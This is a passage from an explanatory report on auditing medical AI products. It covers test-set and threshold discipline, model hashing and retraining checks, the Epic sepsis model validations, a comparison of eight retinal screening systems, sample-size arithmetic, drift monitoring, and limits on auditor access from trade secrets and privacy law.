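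For the pneumonia product, the auditor would want to see that the company tested the final model only once, after freezing it. The company could make the dates of the freeze and the test more credible by sending the hash of the frozen model to an outsider before the test. An auditor can also check whether the run log is complete by looking for gaps in the run numbers, or for computing bills far too large for the runs listed.

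### Setting the threshold

The company should also fix the threshold before it opens the test set. If it waits until it has the scores for the 100 pneumonia films, it can pick a threshold that flags exactly 90 of them. It can then report 90% sensitivity however poor the model is, although a poor model will raise more false alarms. On new patients, the same threshold might catch between about 82% and 94% of pneumonias. A threshold chosen beforehand would leave about as much uncertainty, but the software could then fall short of 90% and fail the test.

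The choice of threshold can greatly change how a product performs. Liu, Krohn and colleagues also built a model to predict whether a tumour would grow in at least one mouse. At a threshold of 0.5, it classed 96.6% of tumours as likely to grow and had a specificity of 3.4%. At 0.72, specificity rose to 80.7%, but sensitivity was only 46.6%. The auditor should therefore ask who chose the threshold, when, and on which data. If hospitals can adjust the threshold, the FDA guidance recommends reporting performance for each available setting or across the possible range.

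### Whether the model sold is the model tested

An auditor can check whether hospitals are getting the tested model by comparing the hash of the weights in the installed product with the hash in the test report. If the hashes differ, the company may have retrained the model or only compressed it. The auditor can then run the same few hundred films through both versions and compare the scores.

The hash should cover the whole software package, not just the model's weights, because a different threshold or way of scaling the images can also change the results. According to the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, American rules require a new device identifier, a code on the product's label, for a new version or model. This helps hospitals track versions, but they depend on the maker to assign the new code.

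### The records an auditor needs

An auditor can make most of these checks only if the company kept the right records at the time.

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Version history of the code | Find the exact programs that split the data and trained the released model |
| Hashes of the datasets and weights | Confirm that the files provided are the ones the company used |
| Random seeds | Repeat the random choices made during splitting and training |
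| Log of every run | Count the versions tried and find each use of the test set |
| Component list | Rebuild the software environment with the same version of every library |

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its apparently random choices, such as the order of the films in training. With the same seed and code, the program should assign the same patients to the test set.

The records have to refer to one another. A hash of the weights is of little use if nobody knows which run produced them, and the log entry for that run should identify the code, the data and the seed. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to explain how they track dataset versions and which development work used which part of the data. Linked records let a company answer without relying on memory.

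### Reading, re-running and retraining

The cheapest check is to read the training records. If they are complete and accurate, an auditor can find patients who appear in both the training and test data, inputs recorded after the prediction would be made, an early look at the test set or a suspicious number of model versions. An auditor who sees only the company's written account will find much less. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies that claimed complex models could predict civil wars far better than older statistical methods. Once they corrected the studies' errors, the complex models did no better than a decades-old method. According to Princeton University's page on the project, nobody could have found those errors by reading the papers.

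A stronger check is to re-run part of the pipeline. The auditor can repeat the split from its seed and compare the resulting lists with the company's, run the released model on the test films, and recalculate the published figures. They can also train a small model twice, once with a suspected leak and once without. *bioLeak* (2026) describes free software for measuring the difference between two such pipelines. A small model may benefit less from a leak than a large one, so finding no difference is only weak evidence that the leak is harmless.

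Full retraining repeats the whole process from the original films. It requires all the data, suitable hardware and perhaps weeks of computing, and it may be impossible if a hospital has withdrawn some films. It can show that the company's data and code produce a model about as good as the one on sale. However, if the company put the same patients in both the training and test sets, retraining with that split will reproduce the inflated result. Comparing the patient lists for the two sets would reveal the error with far less work.

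Full retraining is most useful when the auditor suspects that the records are false, for example because the company secretly trained on the test films. If a model retrained without those films reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on them and the released model reaches 0.97, the company needs to explain the difference. Even a good match does not prove that the released weights came from the recorded run, which is why researchers are working on cryptographic proofs of training.

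### What counts as a match

Retraining rarely produces identical weights, even when nobody has done anything wrong. The company may not have recorded every random seed, or a software library may have changed. Rounding can also make a result depend on the order of the calculations. In the 32-bit number format common in machine learning, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Each small difference changes the weights slightly, and the next training step starts from those changed weights. Engineers can often force a fixed order, but this slows training and may not work on different hardware.

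The auditor should use different tolerances for different checks. Running the same weights on the same films should give almost identical scores, and only films very close to the threshold should change from flagged to unflagged. A difference of two percentage points in sensitivity would suggest that the model, preprocessing or films were not the same.

After retraining, the auditor should compare performance instead of weights. One approach is to retrain the model five times with different seeds and accept the original result if it falls within about three standard deviations of the five-run average. If results are roughly normally distributed, that margin would include an honestly reported result about 95% of the time. Requiring the original result to fall between the lowest and highest of the five would be too strict, because an honestly reported result would fall outside that range one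 time in three.

If the five AUROCs average 0.940 with a standard deviation of 0.003, a published figure of 0.947 would be acceptable, but 0.970 would not. The company probably released its best run, so its figure may well be a little above the average. The auditor should also check how many films the versions classify differently, since two models with the same AUROC can miss different patients. The auditor should set all these limits before seeing the results.

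### Compliance evidence that computers can check

Keeping such records by hand is tedious. In 2021, Oala and colleagues were working to automate parts of an audit with MLflow, a program that tracks training runs. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that only software will be able to keep up with the rules as AI systems grow and change.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes a working tool that records how a model was trained and checks the results against compliance requirements. The tool uses an extended version of OSCAL, a format that the American standards agency NIST developed for computer-security requirements. The extension adds 16 properties for AI, such as the limit a measurement must meet and the reason for that limit. A compliance officer writes the requirements in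 a file, and a developer adds a few lines around the training program. As the program runs, the tool records hashes of the data and weights, a component list and details of the hardware. It then checks the results against the requirements and can log a failure, issue a warning or stop the run.

The team tried the tool on a credit-scoring model and on software that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. For the CT trial, the requirements covered sensitivity, specificity and how closely the outlines matched the reference, broken down by age and sex. The tool produced 37 results, each linked to its requirement. It also produced a hash of the weights and a list of the main software and 47 further components. The paper does not give the accuracy figures.

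The researchers downloaded the CT model already trained, so the trial produced no evidence about how its developers had split the original scans, chosen the version or handled the test set. The case is still realistic, since hospitals and companies often use models that someone else trained. It shows that the tool can document a medical model in use, but the researchers tested whether the tool could document training only on a much simpler credit model, trained on 1,000 records.

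The credit trial also shows why a person still has to read the output. The paper reports a ratio of 0.818 between outcomes for men and women, which passes the 0.80 limit. But the separate rates it lists for the two groups give a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The paper does not explain the difference.

The first author founded the company that develops the tool, although anyone can inspect the tool's code. A common format would help a notified body that reviews products from dozens of companies, but regulators would first have to accept it. Marino and Lane add that checking information from an untrusted supplier without direct access to the underlying material is still unsolved.

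The tool runs on the company's own computers, so a company could train 20 versions and hand over the records of only one. An auditor could make this riskier for the company by asking for the complete log, picking a few training runs at random and having the company repeat them under supervision.

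## Testing the finished model on independent data

Complete training records can show that the pneumonia company split its films properly and opened its test set only once, but not how well the software works at other hospitals. An auditor can measure that by testing the software on films the company has never held. The result depends heavily on which errors the auditor looks for and how many cases the test includes.

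### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu and colleagues proposed a procedure for such a test, the medical algorithmic audit, and one of them tried it on software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. They adapted the audit from a framework that Raji and colleagues had designed for organisations auditing their own AI. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection.

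In the scoping stage, the auditor writes down what the software is for and what it should improve. The hip software was meant to detect fractures near the top of the thigh bone, so that patients would reach an orthopaedic ward and surgery sooner. The hospital is better placed than the developer to define what the software should improve, because two hospitals can want different things from the same product. The auditor also lists outcomes so bad that they should never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb. For the pneumonia software, one might be a patient deteriorating in the waiting room because the software failed to flag an obvious pneumonia.

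Next, the auditor carries out a failure modes and effects analysis, mapping the route from the patient's arrival to treatment and listing what could go wrong at each step. A failure mode is a tendency to go wrong under particular conditions, such as on films from one type of scanner, rather than a single error that may never recur. The auditor scores each failure for severity, frequency and the chance that staff will notice it before it does harm. In the hip audit, severity ran from 1 (minor) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The auditor did not score the chance of noticing because staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures.

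The combined score only ranks the risks. If the auditor multiplies severity by frequency, a missed severe pneumonia (severity 4) that happens about once a month (say, frequency 2) scores 8. A nuisance alarm (severity 2) that happens several times a day (frequency 4) also scores 8, but a clinician would investigate the missed pneumonia first. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the score as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it.

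The auditor should collect documents that include the intended-use statement, descriptions of the datasets, the exact version of the model and all earlier evaluations. If the product combines several models, for example one that outlines the lungs and another that detects disease inside the outline, the auditor needs documents for each. Cases from daily use are valuable but often have no reliable label, so the auditor may have to rely on incident reports and user complaints, and should state how incomplete these are.

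The auditor begins testing by reviewing every known false alarm and miss, along with some correctly handled cases for comparison, to find what the errors have in common. In the hip audit, many of the errors involved patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease. The auditor then labelled all such hips in the dataset and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. The software also missed an extremely obvious fracture. By contrast, 60–70% of radiologists' errors are failures of perception, such as overlooking a faint sign or searching less carefully after finding one abnormality. Software as accurate as a radiologist can therefore miss quite different patients from those a radiologist would miss.

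The auditor then compares subgroups. Some, such as age and sex, are usually in the records already. Others depend on the task, such as X-rays that show a chest drain, and someone may have to label them. The error analysis can reveal further groups, as it did with the abnormal hips. Liu and colleagues treat a poor result in a subgroup as provisional until confirmed in a larger sample. If an auditor compares 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even when the software works equally well in all of them.

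In adversarial testing, the auditor looks for inputs that make the software fail, either by altering existing inputs or by collecting unusually difficult cases. The auditor of the pneumonia product might rotate a film slightly, darken it or submit films of patients with pacemakers.

The last stage, reflection, ends in a decision and a report. The developer can retrain the model, move the threshold or narrow the intended use, while the hospital can restrict or stop its use of the product. The hip auditor suggested excluding patients with deformed bones if further monitoring confirmed the problem. This would protect those patients from a bad reading but may leave them with slower care than everyone else. Liu and colleagues want hospitals to report errors even when staff caught them in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard.

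The procedure has no pass mark, and the paper describes testing as the hardest stage to standardise. It gives one worked example, which cannot show whether a second auditor would have found the same failures.

### How auditors expose shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not part of the disease, such as a surgeon's ink mark beside a skin lesion. Liu and colleagues reproduce an example from Oakden-Rayner's work on pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat many of these patients by putting a drain in the chest, which is visible on later X-rays. A model trained on such X-rays had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on X-rays without them. Patients with drains have already been diagnosed, so the model did worst on the patients for whom it would have been most useful.

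A model can appear to detect a disease when it is only recognising which hospital a scan came from. Liu and colleagues analysed brain scans from four sites and found that the unprocessed images differed most between sites. If one site had supplied most of the patients with a disease, a model could have scored well by recognising that site's scans. Carefully adjusting the images greatly reduced the differences between sites.

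External validation exposes a shortcut only if the new hospital lacks it, and nearly every hospital uses chest drains. An auditor who suspects a particular feature can test for it directly:

- Compare results on cases with and without the feature, as in the pneumothorax example.
- Change the feature and leave the rest of the image alone. Technicians place a letter on X-rays to mark the left or right side, and the auditor can cover it and see whether the score moves.
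- Collect cases in which the feature and the disease do not go together. If the pneumonia software flags healthy patients far more often when their films come from a portable scanner, it may be responding to the scanner.

DeGrave and colleagues used several adversarial tests to show that side markers and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Auditors can also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. A bright patch over the side marker is a good reason to test the model with the marker covered, but Liu and colleagues consider saliency maps weak evidence on their own.

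All these tests require someone to think of the shortcut first. This is hard with images, even though an auditor can see a shortcut such as a drain, and harder with medical records, where the shortcut may be an order that a doctor has just placed.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical record software used by more than half of American hospitals, released a model that calculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic's internal documents and other data it had reported put the model's AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

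Researchers at the University of Michigan, an Epic customer, tested the model on their own hospital's records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers defined sepsis by federal surveillance criteria, or by a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

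At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6 or more, the published figures give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Even the 12% figure overstates the benefit, because doctors had already treated most of the 843 correctly flagged patients in time. Only 183 of them had not received prompt antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each patient who might have been treated sooner because of one.

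Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each labeled sepsis cases. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, but argued that it had measured something other than what matters to patients.

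Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It said the researchers' threshold was fairly low, suitable for a team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. It also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs.

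A higher threshold would indeed have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed even more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Adjusting the model itself to local patients might have raised the AUROC, and Epic later built this step into the product. Epic's point about secrecy was fair with respect to its customers, but outsiders could see neither the formula nor the accuracy reports.

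A later University of Michigan study tested whether the model was picking up on doctors' suspicions. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model's accuracy was no better than a coin toss when the researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

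Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The original version, run silently on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84.

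The new version still produces many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff who responded to every score above the threshold would respond to 21 to 35 scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more patients.

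The AUROCs also leave out some of the sickest people. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The study also counted a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may have prompted those orders. That could make the model look more accurate than it is, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. The study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

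These studies prompted closer scrutiny of a widely used product, but the hospitals that ran them could test the model because they had bought it from Epic. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

### Eight eye-screening systems on the same patients

A hospital choosing between products needs to see them tested on the same patients. England's National Health Service (NHS) offers people with diabetes regular photographs of the retina, because diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels and eventually cause blindness. Trained graders look at the images and refer patients with serious damage to a hospital. Several companies sell software that could remove the low-risk images from the graders' queue.

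Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), invited 25 companies to have their software tested on images from the screening programme in north-east London. They gave the companies 15 months to submit a product, and eight did. The test used about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits by 126,365 people in 2021 and 2022. None of the companies had used these images to develop its product.

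Clinical staff removed names and other identifying details from the images and uploaded them to a trusted research environment, a secure computer system in which researchers can analyse data without releasing them. The companies sent their software there to process the images offline and never received the images themselves. The researchers stored the human grades and the patients' age, sex and ethnicity separately, and matched them to the software's results by code number. No company could see the human grades or adjust its product to them.

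The eight systems' sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and they wrongly flagged between 13.5% and 69.5% of patients without such disease. NEC's product had the highest sensitivity but also the most false alarms, and would have left graders with 74% of all visits to review. MONA's would have left them with 23%, but it missed about one in six cases that needed referral. Only Remidio's product met both NHS standards for human graders, a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. However, a programme could reasonably accept more false alarms from triage software than from graders, because the software's false alarms only send images to a grader, while a grader's can send a patient to hospital.

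The results for the three largest ethnic groups were as follows, leaving out images that the graders could not assess when calculating sensitivity:

| System | Sensitivity, % (White / Black / South Asian) | False alarms, % (White / Black / South Asian) |
|---|---|---|
| Artelus | 91.0 / 83.9 / 86.4 | 54.4 / 37.8 / 38.5 |
| EyeNuk | 97.8 / 98.5 / 98.3 | 35.8 / 48.1 / 39.7 |
| EyeCheckup | 96.4 / 94.2 / 96.1 | 62.4 / 56.7 / 60.3 |
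| MONA | 82.5 / 84.0 / 84.6 | 10.0 / 16.3 / 15.1 |
| NEC | 99.1 / 98.2 / 98.6 | 70.5 / 69.3 / 68.9 |
| OphtAI | 92.4 / 87.4 / 89.3 | 25.2 / 26.7 / 25.5 |
| Remidio | 87.8 / 85.3 / 87.1 | 17.2 / 21.8 / 19.7 |
| Retmarker | 87.6 / 80.3 / 82.8 | 32.5 / 23.6 / 19.4 |

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the systems performed equitably. For moderate and severe disease, each system's performance typically differed by less than 2 percentage points between groups. Most of the variation came from the mildest cases that still need referral, in which early damage has reached the macula, the centre of the retina.

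That conclusion is fair for the most dangerous disease, but a buyer should still read the whole table. Artelus and Retmarker each caught referable disease about 7 percentage points more often in White patients than in Black patients. Both also raised more false alarms in White patients, as if the software had a lower threshold for them. Age made a larger difference for some products. MONA's caught 90.2% of referable disease in people under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over.

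The severity of the missed cases matters too. Among 18,887 cases of referable disease in people with good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 that led to an urgent referral. The mapping stage of an audit calls for this kind of information, which sensitivity alone does not provide.

The reference label can miss damage because a second grader checked every visit in which the first had seen any damage, but only 10% of those in which the first had seen none. If the software found damage that the first grader had missed, the study would usually count it as a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that this favours the human graders in the comparison with software.

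Participation was voluntary, and 17 of the 25 companies did not take part. Some may have had no suitable version ready, but a company that expected a poor result could decline without penalty. The eight participants' products may therefore be better than the market as a whole. Even so, publishing results under the products' names is unusual. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a similar comparison of four named products on images from Tanzania, and also says that such studies are uncommon.

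### How many patients a subgroup needs

The London team chose about 200,000 visits because it wanted reliable results for the rarest and most serious form of the disease in each of the three main ethnic groups. A simpler sum shows why such tests become so large. Suppose an auditor expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. The usual approximation for the number of diseased cases is:

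n = 1.96² × 0.90 × (1 − 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 139

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. If 1% of patients have the disease, the auditor needs about 13,900 patients in each subgroup to find 139 cases. Four ethnic groups would require about 55,600 patients, and dividing each by sex would double that. The 1% rate is realistic because the most serious form of diabetic eye disease appeared in 1,978 of the 201,438 London visits with complete grades.

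Measuring sensitivity more precisely, to within 1 point, takes about 3,460 cases, which would require 346,000 patients at the same disease frequency. Comparing two groups also takes more cases than measuring each of them. With 139 cases in each group, the uncertainty about the difference is about 7 points either way, so a true gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

An auditor can save work by selecting known cases from an archive instead of testing the model on every arriving patient. The pneumonia auditor could select 139 films with confirmed pneumonia from each subgroup, and a similar number without it. But an archive contains only cases that have already been diagnosed, which may be the easier ones. The auditor would also have to recalculate predictive values using the frequency of pneumonia in an emergency department.

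### An error rate below 1 in 100,000

Claims that errors almost never happen require even larger tests. Suppose a company says that its software makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 100,000 outputs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n independent outputs would be (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. An auditor would therefore have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no serious errors to support the claim with 95% confidence. If the auditor found one, the required number of outputs would rise to about 474,000.

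Texas investigated a claim of this kind by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells generative AI for summarising hospital patients' records for staff. According to the Texas Attorney General, at least four major hospitals in the state had been sending the company patient data in real time. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement generated by the software.

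The state alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. It settled with the company in 2024, and no court ruled on whether the claims were true. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, and Healthcare Dive reports that the company said the settlement was not financial. According to Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, the five-year agreement requires Pieces either to explain how it defines and calculates any such measure it advertises or to have an independent auditor substantiate it.

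Pieces had recently announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had plenty of outputs to test, but checking them is slow. If a clinician took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, 300,000 summaries would take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. If the clinician noticed only half of the serious errors, twice as many summaries would be needed. A competency test for generative AI might have 300 questions, and even a perfect score would only support a claim that the error rate is below about 1%.

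The company could use another program to do the checking, but an auditor would then need to know how many errors that program misses. The error rate also depends on how the company defines it. If each summary contains 50 statements, a rate of 1 serious error per 100,000 statements means that up to 1 summary in 2,000 has a serious error. Requiring a company to disclose the definition, the method and the number of outputs checked would let a hospital do this calculation itself.

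### Testing again after installation

A test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. Liu and colleagues list several kinds of dataset shift, meaning a change in the data that reaches a model. The patients may change, the disease may become more common or look different, the hospital may buy new scanners, or experts may label cases differently. Drift is a loss of accuracy over time caused by such changes.

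The COVID-19 pandemic suddenly changed how often Epic's original sepsis model issued alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

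The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were right. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Counting alerts is still a useful check because it needs no labels and can be done every day. If the count changes suddenly, the hospital knows that something needs investigating. A steady count is less informative, since a model can miss more patients and raise more false alarms without changing the total.

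A change in accuracy takes longer to detect. Suppose a hospital uses the pneumonia software on 1,000 films a month, of which 100 show pneumonia. From one month's cases, the hospital can measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 percentage points, and from four months' cases to within about 3. A drop to 85% would therefore be hard to recognise in the first month. A hospital with a tenth as many films would need more than three years to collect 400 pneumonia cases.

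A radiologist who has seen the software's flag may be more inclined to report pneumonia, which would bias the labels. The hospital can reduce this effect by having someone reread a random sample of films without seeing the flags. Before going live, the hospital can run the software for a few months without showing anyone its output and use the result as a baseline. It should repeat the test whenever the company updates the product or the hospital replaces a scanner.

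Liu and colleagues suggest setting a hard stop in advance, a minimum performance below which the hospital immediately withdraws the software. For example, the hospital could suspend the pneumonia product if it catches fewer than 160 of the latest 200 pneumonias. At a single check, software with a true sensitivity of 90% would almost never fail, while software that had fallen to 75% would fail about 94% of the time. Agreeing on the limit beforehand spares the hospital an argument about whether a bad result justifies withdrawal. The hospital also needs a plan for working without the software, since suddenly withdrawing it can harm patients if staff have come to depend on it.

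Overall figures can hide a decline that affects only some patients. Rebocho and colleagues use the term fairness drift for changes over time that make a system's performance less equal between groups. Monitoring for it is slow at a single hospital. If women over 80 make up 6% of the patients and get pneumonia as often as everyone else, the hospital will see about six such cases a month and need almost two years to collect 139. Hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their results, perhaps through an outside assessment body, if they use the same version of the software and label their cases the same way.

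## Trade secrets, patient privacy and how much access an auditor needs

The companies in London's eye-screening comparison volunteered for it, and researchers in Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model because their hospital had bought it. An outside auditor who asks the pneumonia company for its patient lists and training logs has no such advantage. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a European notified body will have a legal right to see the datasets, but most other auditors will still need permission. The company may refuse because of trade secrets, a contract, patient privacy, an agreement with a hospital or the cost, and each obstacle needs a different remedy.

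### Laws, contracts and cost

In the United States and the EU, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Training data, labels, weights and logs of failed experiments can all qualify. The owner can sue people who take or leak such information, but may still show it to an auditor, and it remains a trade secret if the auditor first signs a confidentiality agreement. A company that cites trade-secret law when it denies an auditor access is therefore usually choosing to do so, unless the secret belongs to a supplier.

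The FDA has less freedom to share information, because federal law makes it a crime for its staff to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation. When someone requests a file under the Freedom of Information Act, the FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before releasing it. It even withholds some information from the applicant, such as what a supplier has filed in a device master file. An auditor therefore can't expect to get the pneumonia company's full submission from the FDA, but the company is free to provide a copy because the agency's duty of confidentiality doesn't apply to it. Some companies have already promised to share part of this information. Instead of a 510(k) summary for publication, a company may file a statement promising to send its safety and effectiveness information within 30 days to anyone who asks, excluding trade secrets, confidential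 commercial information and patient identifiers.

A contract can block even an audit that reveals no secrets. A software licence may forbid a hospital from letting outsiders use the product, reverse-engineering it or publishing test results without the vendor's approval. The 21st Century Cures Act limits such terms for developers of certified health record software, who generally may not stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience with it. The rule does not cover a company that sells only X-ray software. Vendors reasonably fear that a hospital will test an old version or use the wrong threshold and then publish a damaging result. A fair compromise is to give the vendor 30 days to comment before publication, but no veto. A hospital is most likely to get these terms if it negotiates them before signing the contract.

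Patient privacy law treats auditors differently depending on whom they work for. Under HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, a hospital can show identifiable records to an auditor it hires as a contractor to check the quality of its care. It can also disclose records to the FDA for certain oversight purposes. An auditor hired by the company that makes the algorithm will often need the patients' authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or data without identifiers. Data without identifiers are enough for measuring accuracy, but they don't let the auditor trace an image back to the patient's record. In the EU, an auditor needs a legal ground for seeing personal health data or must work on behalf of someone who has one.

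Hospital data agreements can be stricter than privacy law. American hospitals often share a "limited data set", which leaves out names and most other direct identifiers. The agreement for such a dataset must specify who may use or receive it and must forbid the recipient from identifying patients. If the pneumonia company's agreements mention only its own staff, letting an auditor open the films would break them. To give the auditor access, the company would have to renegotiate with all three hospitals, and one might refuse. The company could easily have avoided this by naming independent auditors in the original agreements.

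Even if everyone consents, somebody has to retrieve the records, pay the radiologists and free up engineers to explain the code. Marino and Lane cite one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system. These figures cover much more than an audit, but even a fraction of them would be a noticeable expense for a small company.

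### Why companies guard their data

Developers have good reasons for some of their secrecy. *Trust, but Verify*, a 2020 Duke University white paper by Silcox, Rai and Sharma, points out that patents and copyright do not protect raw data. US Supreme Court decisions had also made diagnostics and software harder to patent, which gave companies more reason to rely on secrecy. Every venture capitalist the team interviewed saw secrecy about training data and model details as a key way to protect an investment.

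A secret is also hard to recover once it is out. A rival that obtained the pneumonia company's labelled films could skip years of collecting and labelling, and an auditor might later work for that rival. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders have used even black-box access to extract training data and to train imitations of a model. A competitor could run 100,000 of its own films through the pneumonia software and use the scores as free labels. The model itself may also expose patients, because trained models can memorise sensitive examples, as Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *zkLLMPoT*.

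These arguments are strong against publishing the data or sending copies to every interested researcher, but much weaker against letting one auditor inspect the data on the company's own computers under a confidentiality agreement. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) suggests that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. A company with something to hide can give the same reasons for secrecy as an honest one, so an auditor can learn little from a refusal.

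Companies told Silcox and colleagues that they did not mind showing regulators details of their models but were reluctant to hand over detailed training data. According to the interviews, the FDA was receiving summaries at the time and not asking for the full data. The team also read the patents behind three products the FDA had cleared, including the stroke software ContaCT, and found at most a brief, very general discussion of training data, the training process or validation. This makes an auditor's job harder, because access to the model alone would not reveal mislabelled films or patients who appear in both the training and test sets.

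### Which access answers which question

Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. It gives the auditor some internal information, and even a little can help. An auditor who sees only whether the pneumonia software flagged a film can measure sensitivity and specificity at one threshold. With the underlying score as well, the auditor can calculate the AUROC and check calibration. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. It helps to consider these separately, because a company may provide documents but withhold data.

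| Question | Access that can answer it | What the auditor also needs |
|---|---|---|
| How many pneumonias does the software miss here? | Black-box | Local films with reliable labels |
| Does it miss more in some groups of patients? | Black-box | Enough labelled cases in every group |
| Does it rely on a side marker or a type of scanner? | Black-box if the auditor already suspects the feature; white-box can help find unsuspected ones | Films with and without the feature |
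| Can a slight change to a film reverse the result? | Black-box finds some such changes; white-box finds them more efficiently | A judgement about which changes could occur in practice |
| Did the company count uncertain reports as negative? | Documents, with training data to confirm | The original radiology reports |
| Did any patient appear in both training and testing? | Patient lists from the training data | Hospitals' keys, in case one person has two codes |
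| Are the training labels right? | Training data | Medical records and new readers |
| How often did the company use the test set? | Complete run logs | A way to detect missing runs |
| Can the recorded process produce a model this good? | Permission to re-run training | All the data, code and settings |

An auditor with white-box access may still need other kinds of access. They could examine every weight in the pneumonia model without learning how many versions the company tried on the test set.

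### Testing the case for deeper access

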